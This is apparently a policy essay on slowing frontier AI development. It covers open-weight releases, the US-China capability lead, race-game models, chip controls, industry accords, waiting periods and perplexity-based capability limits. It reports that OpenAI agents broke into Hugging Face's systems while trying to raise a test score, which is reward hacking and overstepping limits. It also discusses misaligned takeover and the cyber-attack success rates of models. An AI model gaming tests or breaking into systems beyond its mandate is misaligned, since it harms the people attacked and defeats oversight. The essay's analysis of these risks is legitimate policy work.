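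The hurdle of 0.25 percent is the same one a common rule would use, so each lab has reason to slow to the coordinated pace even without a rule. Average research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power and the risk of catastrophe to 6 percent. Awarding the prize by lottery while keeping findings private would achieve less, because each lab would still ignore the danger it imposed on the others. Research would remain at 0.33 percent and the risk at 12 percent.

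Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. First, labs publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. A three-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent. Second, labs keep some research private, which gives them something to race for beyond what they share. Third, published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

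Open-weight models are even further from the ideal than this suggests, because releasing weights is not the same as sharing findings. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. The developers that publish today are also mostly followers. A closed leader can still get ahead by using what they release and keeping its own discoveries private.

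Even ideal openness would not be enough for a bargain. It would reduce the average step in the running example to about 0.07, as a common rule would, and steps that small would allow a bargain to survive. But everyone would have strong models, so nobody could promise to honor the bargain on behalf of all the copies.

### When trailing models matter

Open-weight models are not the strongest AI systems, which is a good reply to much of this worry. If frontier systems have already raised the AI side's chance of winning a conflict to 0.20, releasing a model that could have raised it only to 0.15 may add little risk.

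Tests partly support the reply. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with the best closed models. One test asked each model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best closed models completed 28.5.

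Running many copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower success rate. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. If attempts are independent, ten copies of a model with a 10 percent success rate have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by a leading closed model. This comparison favors the weaker model, because the simulated network had no active defenders and repeated failures would alert real ones. Copies of one model may also all fail for the same reason.

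A trailing open-weight model can also matter more than a stronger model whose developer restricts access. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. About five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee report, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. The chairs conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month gap in cybersecurity. Their example suggests a gap of five months, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven, so the gap has not closed. But an ability once limited to selected users became available to anyone, and users could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

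In the earlier example of a hidden model, the developer might have planned to release the model's abilities in several small steps. If a rival publishes an equally strong model first, the AI side's chance of winning jumps from 0.16 to 0.35 at once, which is too large an increase for the bargain to hold.

Because open models lag behind the strongest closed models, defenders can use the closed models to prepare before attackers have anything similar. Open models also help defenders. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But security fixes take time to reach users. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates,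 for roughly $1,000 each.

The reply also leaves out the leader's response. If the leader moved 60 percent faster to stay ahead of free competitors, a step of 0.10 would become 0.16 and break the bargain, even if the open models never came near the frontier.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by three to eight months. If closed developers halved their speed and open-weight developers kept their pace, the closed developers would stay ahead for about 6 to 16 months. After that, open-weight developers would set the frontier. The strongest of them are in China, so a purely American agreement would not cover them.

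## Competition between the United States and China

American companies could all slow down together and still lose control of the pace of AI progress once Chinese developers caught up. How long that would take depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is six months ahead, for example, can fall six months behind its own schedule before its rival catches up.

### How much time a lead buys

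Suppose both countries could develop AI at the same full speed, but the leader slows to a fraction f of it while the follower does not. If the lead is L months, the follower draws level after:

L/(1 − f) months

By then the leader is exactly L months behind where it would otherwise have been, whatever f is. Slowing gently spreads the same delay over a longer period.

Even a useful lead may allow very few safe steps in a bargain with AI systems. Suppose developing AI at full speed raises the AI side's chance of winning by 0.30 a year, and the parties can renegotiate once a year. To stay within the limit of 0.15 from the running example, the United States would have to develop AI at half speed. With a six-month lead, it could do so for one year, or one safe step, after which Chinese developers would set the pace.

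Most Western estimates put the U.S. lead over China at six months or slightly more. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally say around six months. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November, puts the lead at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times China's computing power. That ratio agrees with data from Mantell and Stewart, who report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that a manager at Alibaba's cloud business said at a conference in June that China was only "100 days behind".

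Chinese newspapers often describe the gap between American and Chinese models as a difference in test scores, which makes it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Newer tests show a larger gap. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 on the index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the previous version and now ranks twelfth. 祁 thinks the new tests reveal a gap that older ones missed, which fits the earlier finding that open-weight models do worse on private tests.

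The table shows how long each lead would last if only the United States slowed down. The last row uses a lead that Anthropic hopes the United States could have by 2028.

| Estimate | Lead and total delay | Time until China draws level at half speed | At three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba manager | 3 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Volz and Metz | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
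| Wang, upper figure | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Anthropic, upper figure | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The United States may have more room to slow down than its apparent lead suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. But a lead can disappear suddenly if a spy steals a model's trained parameters, and a country that has already used up its lead cannot slow down in an emergency without falling behind.

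It also matters when the leader uses its slack. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months before AI surpasses human scientists, so a month of delay helps most near the end. A government that saved its lead for that period would have to recognize when it had begun, and might have lost the lead by then.

### One year or many

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want slower progress, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs. In the September essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the problems that matter. Researchers can now learn a great deal about misalignment from existing models.

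A common objection to pacing is that alignment research depends on having stronger models to study, so slowing AI development would slow that research too. If existing models give researchers enough to study for a year or two, the objection is much weaker during that time. It could become stronger again later, because methods that work on today's models may fail on much stronger ones.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in a year or two, even with help from AI systems. Since the American lead is far shorter than the time required, the group concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement.

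In Gan's model, both sides could be right about the effect of delay, because a year could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and still leave most of it in place. In the main scenario, a common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. Lowering it to 6 percent takes a delay of 51 months. The model cannot settle the dispute, since several of its inputs come from the AI Futures Project's own example.

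Even by Amodei's figures, the current lead allows six to nine months of slack, which is less than one year, let alone two. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead, but by the arithmetic above, this is true only if China also slows down or could not keep up anyway. Smaller measures fit within the lead. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build its successors would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

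Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what to do first. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

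### Chip controls

The United States tries to slow China down mainly by controlling exports of advanced chips. Amodei wants it to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier models and that China has stayed close partly through loopholes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, these loopholes include smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months if it closed them.

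That is about as long as Amodei's "extra year or two", so the two proposals are compatible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat its forecast with some caution.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes one loophole that let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

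Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would add about three months to its average lag. A developer falls a month further behind for each month between releases, so six extra months add three on average, even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as before. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other Chinese companies released strong models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says China could fall up to nine months behind, which is the top of Wang's range and well below Anthropic's estimate.

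Computing power may also matter less than these plans assume. If quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, as in Gan's model, then American developers' sevenfold advantage should make them about 2.6 times as fast. It is hard to explain why Chinese developers lag by only six to nine months unless they make up most of the difference through efficiency and by learning from American models. Stopping distillation might therefore lengthen the American lead as much as cutting off chips would.

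A longer lead makes AI progress safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Chip controls slow the follower without slowing the frontier. If American companies used a two-year lead to race each other, the steps in AI progress would be no smaller.

The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Paul Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the aggressive American approach risks a conflict between the two countries and undoes progress toward a global framework for AI safety. One reason to agree with him is that a government under sanctions can't easily tell a proposal to make AI safer from another attempt to hold the country back. But controls also give the United States something to trade. It could offer China more chips in return for limits that inspectors can check, but only if American leaders were willing to give up some of the advantage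 the controls protect.

### How pacing looks from China

Chinese officials and commentators have mostly treated the call for pacing as an attempt to preserve American dominance. When a reporter asked about Amodei's September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said they would hamper global governance of AI.

Analysts quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times were blunter. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports the view of Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, that those in the lead want everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. Ma predicted that no company would slow down itself. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that Amodei's essay came out the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, while the company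 was buying enormous amounts of computing power. Another analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, says the leading companies want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others.

Part of this criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic has delayed its next model and OpenAI's Sam Altman says his company has slowed its internal development too. But the delays are short, and the analysts are right that an equal slowdown helps the country that is ahead, whatever its motives. If both countries went at half speed, the capability gap between them would stay the same, and China would need twelve months instead of six to close it. Amodei's proposal also combines the slowdown with chip controls, so China would have to accept both a slower pace and a continuing disadvantage.

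Chinese experts explained their position in more detail on December 2, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the South China Morning Post's report on the event. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety rules.

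Both accepted some limits:

- Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.
- Gong wants developers to report incidents by law, and wants China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, which is to wait for evidence that a particular system is dangerous. Controlling the pace of all frontier development is cruder, but it does not depend on recognizing the dangerous system in time.

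Gao's limit on systems that rewrite their goals is close to, though not the same as, Amodei's limit on systems that build their own successors without human understanding. Goldstein's cap on AI power also rules out recursive self-improvement. A rule against both goal-rewriting and successor-building might be easier to negotiate than a general speed limit, because neither country would have to call it a slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that self-improving AI dominated the discussion in Hong Kong and that the panelists agreed the industry was already dealing with it.

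China's main international project is a new organization for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The organization aims to build infrastructure and skills in poorer countries, and President Xi Jinping has used it to promote open-source AI as a public good. This would spread AI more widely without slowing work on the most advanced models, and wider use of open-weight models would make a later limit harder to enforce.

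### What the two governments have agreed

American officials reject a slowdown for much the same reason that Chinese analysts are suspicious of it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium on AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said companies should be accountable for what they build, but also stressed staying ahead. President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

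These officials value the lead for its own sake. Amodei's plan depends on a government giving up some of its lead to gain time, which a government won't do if its main aim is to stay as far ahead as possible.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the meeting resulted in both a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xi also said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

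An incident channel could be very useful if one country lost control of an AI system that was attacking the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake the attack for an act of war. But the channel would not reveal how fast either country was developing AI or impose any limits. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but Kanchwala writes that there was no sign of further talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Kanchwala describes the status of both the channel and the dialogue as unclear.

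The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has suggested the more ambitious step of using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would be a sensible first step because verification takes time to develop and neither government would have to commit to a slowdown yet.

### Racing into a shared danger

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) offers an explanation for why the danger of a catastrophe that would harm both countries does not restrain them more. In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets nearly everything, and if its AI is misaligned, both players suffer the same loss.

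A simplified version of the game shows why a larger loss from catastrophe does not make the players wait. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, p the chance of catastrophe and D each player's loss if one occurs.

- Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD − I.
- Coming second is worth −pD, because the second player gets no prize and suffers any catastrophe too.
- The advantage of going first is therefore (1 − p)V − I.

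The loss D appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. With V = 100, I = 10 and p = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Deploying first | Coming second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −25 | 40 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |

In the lower two rows, deploying has a negative expected value, but each player still prefers going first to coming second. Tan calls such conditions the "suicide region". The region grows as D rises, because a larger potential loss makes the expected value of deploying negative for more values of the prize.

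The argument depends on the players believing that somebody will deploy. If neither does, each gets 0, which is much better than −60 or −960, so a player that expected its rival to wait would wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the time before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first.

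The cancellation also requires both states to be equally dangerous. Suppose that a state's own AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. Going first then adds 10 percentage points of risk, and in the example above, the state prefers to come second once D exceeds 400. If it thinks its rival is the more reckless one, a larger D makes it more eager to go first. So a state's opinion of its rival can matter more than its opinion of the danger, and two states that each think the other is more reckless will both hurry.

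Tan considers two ways to close the suicide region. Liability would make whoever deploys an unsafe AI pay for the harm. In Tan's model, the liability has to reach 2D, the combined loss of both players. Prize-sharing would give the second player part of the winnings. In the simplified example, the advantage of going first disappears if the winner gives up 40 percent of the prize.

Both remedies are harder to apply between states than between companies. No court can collect damages from a superpower, least of all after a catastrophe. A promise to share the prize is also subject to the commitment problem. Sharing would be more credible if it started early, while both countries were still strong, for example through joint ownership of data centers or a steady exchange of the benefits of AI.

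Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to threaten humanity, will not stop the race, because the prize for winning remains. The events of 2026 partly fit this prediction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several company leaders called for slower progress, but the US and Chinese governments rejected the idea.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any country's own interest, even if that country would probably win. They define racing as letting AI policy be driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. The case for racing, as they reconstruct it, makes four assumptions:

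- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means the ability to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- Other countries are racing or will race.

Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with the payoffs in the first column below, stressing that only the order of the numbers matters. The other columns subtract 1.5 or 3 from both countries' payoffs whenever either country races, to represent a shared danger.

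| Outcome for a country | No shared danger | Danger costs 1.5 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back | No level is enough | 80% | 50% |

If a country is certain that its rival will race, racing is better by 2 points in every column, which is Tan's cancellation effect. But if the country thinks its rival might hold back, the danger matters a great deal. The greater the danger, the less confident the country needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too. The disagreement between Tan's model and the case against racing is therefore mostly about whether the rival might still hold back.

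Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is, and that a country's own behavior affects its rival's choice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. The statements from Hong Kong are consistent with this. Gao wants fast development, but developing AI for economic growth is different from trying to dominate the world with it. However, public statements are weak evidence of a government's plans, and Chinese leaders could change their minds if they came to believe that the United States was racing for domination.

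Much of the case against racing concerns its dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five, which rest on largely separate assumptions, so doubts about one leave the others standing:

- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- Whoever controls an aligned AGI misuses it to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society breaks down.
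- People gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control, even though each system does what its users want.

The third danger is Fearon's commitment problem again, this time between states. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI also worsens Fearon's other obstacle, because AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles.

Winning the race may bring less advantage than supporters of racing expect. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so destroy the rival's ability to retaliate. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts this because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts. If the loser could still defend itself with nuclear weapons, coming second would be much less terrible, and in Tan's model the advantage of going first would shrink.

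The case against racing is weakest when a country's rival really is determined to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may then be justified. They mainly propose preventing that situation through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. States could try to deter racing by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to a decisive advantage.

### What verified restraint would require

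A country that needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival is holding back will not rely on promises. According to Anthropic, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a meaningful slowdown would at minimum require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

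Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Frontier training needs very large data centers, which are visible in satellite images, and specialized chips that only a few companies make. Finding out what a data center is computing is much harder, because the same chips can train a new model, run an existing one for customers or test research ideas.

Plan S, one of the deals Lifland recommends, is a draft treaty based on this difference. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, since better methods would let a cheater do more with fewer chips. Policing research is probably the hardest part, because a small team can work on an algorithm without leaving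 much for an inspector to find.

How quickly inspectors need to detect a violation depends on who commits it. Suppose both countries agree to go at half speed, the United States is six months ahead, and China secretly continues at full speed. China gains half a month on the United States every month, so it needs a year to reach the frontier. Until then, its cheating does not raise the step size, as long as the strongest AI determines the AI side's power. If the United States cheats instead, the frontier immediately advances at full speed. In the earlier example, the AI side's chance of winning would rise by 0.30 a year instead of 0.15, and the bargain would fail.

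A lead therefore also protects a country against cheating. The AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate afterward would give up some of this protection in the hope of making China more willing to agree. If the United States paused for four months and China kept going, a six-month lead would shrink to two months. Under the half-speed agreement, China could then reach the frontier after only four months of cheating.

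China has no such insurance, so it has good reason to demand stricter inspections of American labs than Americans might expect to accept. The labs would worry that inspectors could learn their methods. Limits on computing power have an advantage here over limits on capability, because an inspector who counts chips and measures the computing power a training run uses needs to know much less than one who examines the training itself.

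An agreement would also have to cover released models, because if a signatory's developers published the weights of a strong model, developers in countries outside the treaty could build on it. Each government would need enough authority over its companies to hold them to the agreed pace.

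## Common speed rules for AI companies

Most of the leading American AI companies say they would accept a slower pace if their rivals did too. In Gan's model, a common speed rule lowers the risk of catastrophe far more than one lab can by slowing down alone. But so far the companies have agreed only on safety audits. Only one of the three main proposals in Congress would let the government limit how fast AI capability grows.

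### Support for pacing inside the industry

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require.

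The signatories requested the means to slow down, not a slowdown itself. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm will pace itself if it expects the other to, this common knowledge could be enough to change what firms do. It would not be enough in Gan's model, where a lab gains by speeding up even when it knows the others are holding back. If Gan's model is closer to the truth, the companies need an enforced rule.

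Amodei's September essay went further than the employees had. It called on AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all endorsed the idea within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the competing AI labs, disagreed. The endorsements did not bind the companies because no rule had been written yet. Later that month, the companies had a chance to write one at the White House.

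### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of safety measures that each company agreed to put in place:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
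- An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". It has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish what the auditors find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

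None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop stronger models. Gan therefore treats the accord as something that might increase safety research but leaves the race alone. To see how much that could achieve, Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety:

| Safety share | Research share when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
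| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A common speed rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points with no extra safety research, while five times as much safety research lowers it by about 21 points. The effect of extra safety research is limited partly because labs race harder when AI becomes safer. By Gan's formulas, the risk at a 25 percent safety share would be about 46 percent if the labs kept their research at 50 percent.

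The racing figure in the bottom row is probably too pessimistic. A lab that spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety and 75 percent on research has none left to serve customers. Labs in the model lose nothing by this, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their calculations. Real companies need that revenue, so they would speed up less.

However, the accord does not require any company to spend 25 percent, or any other share, of its computing power on safety. Its main value may come from auditing, which Gan doesn't model. Auditors who know a company's systems well could catch a dangerous model before it does harm, and later check whether the company was keeping to a speed limit.

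### Making new models wait

In the November essay, Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve other AI systems. In the passage that Lifland quotes, this work covers a wide range. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which worries nobody. At the other, an AI would build its own successor, which would build the next, without any human involvement or understanding.

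It would be hard to write a law that allowed some of these tasks and banned others. Amodei suggests a waiting period instead. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which still lets it use the new model for safety and security work.

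Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, worked out the effect using the AI Futures Project's latest model of an AI takeoff. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Waiting period | Delay to superintelligence | Delay per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 2.6 days |
| 60 days | 126 days | 2.1 days |

The effect is limited because the company continues its research during the wait, using the best model it already uses, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose researchers work three times as fast with the new model as without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the old one. In a 60-day wait, they get as much done with the old model as they would have in 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays the company by 10 days. The total delay is longer because every new model has to wait, and earlier waits also delay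 the models that follow.

Lifland's own estimates are similar, with a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. They come from the same group's modeling, so they don't provide independent support.

Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He makes the optimistic assumption that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capability. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add up to only 84 days.

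A 60-day wait would help a bargain with AI systems but would not be enough. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, it would add 126 days to the takeoff. If the takeoff would otherwise last 18 months with an average step of 0.25, this would reduce the average step to about 0.20. Reducing it to 0.15, the limit in the running example, would take an extra 12 months, which at the same rate means a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day seems to achieve less as the wait grows. In Gan's main scenario, a delay of about four months for every lab lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent.

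However, averages may understate the benefit of a waiting period. In Gan's model, half of the growth in capability happens in the last three months of the takeoff, because AI systems keep speeding up their own improvement. A waiting period weakens that feedback, so it may shrink the largest steps the most. The wait also gives people time to test a new model before it can influence its successors, which matters because a misaligned model that helped build the next one might pass on its goals.

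### Checking the wait

A company could cheat by using a new model early or by pretending that it was an old one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the developer sends an auditor a hash of each version of a model. A hash is a short string computed from the model's weights, and in practice changing the weights changes the string. If the company later claims that a model has completed the waiting period, the auditor can look up the model's hash in its records and see when it was received, without ever seeing the model itself.

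Annawang's rule is stricter than Anthropic's because a company could use a model only for safety testing during the waiting period. This avoids arguments over whether a particular project counts as safety research or capability research. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. It would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

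A company could continue training a model while waiting for a version to be tested. Annawang gives two reasons for allowing this. If training had to stop for each test, developers would submit fewer versions. They would also save up better training methods during the delay and use them all at once afterward, which would again cause a sudden jump in capability.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would add a condition. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. This would address the danger of hidden models, because outsiders would know how strong AI had become before a company used it to build the next model.

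The drawback of Patel's rule is that a company would have to choose between falling behind and releasing a model that criminals might misuse. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under Patel's rule, that pause would also keep Anthropic from using the new models for research, so it would have a strong reason to end the pause early. Giving outside evaluators access during the wait would provide some of the same information with less risk of misuse.

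### Limits on capability

A waiting period slows AI progress but doesn't limit how capable AI may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would agree on the limits and revise them over time, and a company could exceed one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

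This is close to the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the companies could tell where the threshold was and never crossed it, they would move exactly as fast as safety research allowed. Amodei's plan for legislation would similarly block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

Both plans require a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

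perplexity = (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a limit would set a value that models must not go below.

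Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It takes little compute to calculate, it changes gradually, and an auditor can measure it on new text that no developer has seen. Amodei credited OpenAI with the idea. But on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised several objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

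Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model can learn to plan, use tools and work for days on a task without getting better at predicting text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover have a similar worry about training that comes after pretraining. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust a model to predict ordinary text badly but still work well for customers.

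Kaplan's third objection is that a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't count. More reinforcement learning could make AI less safe, because a model that learns to earn rewards may also learn to cheat for them. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a higher score on a test.

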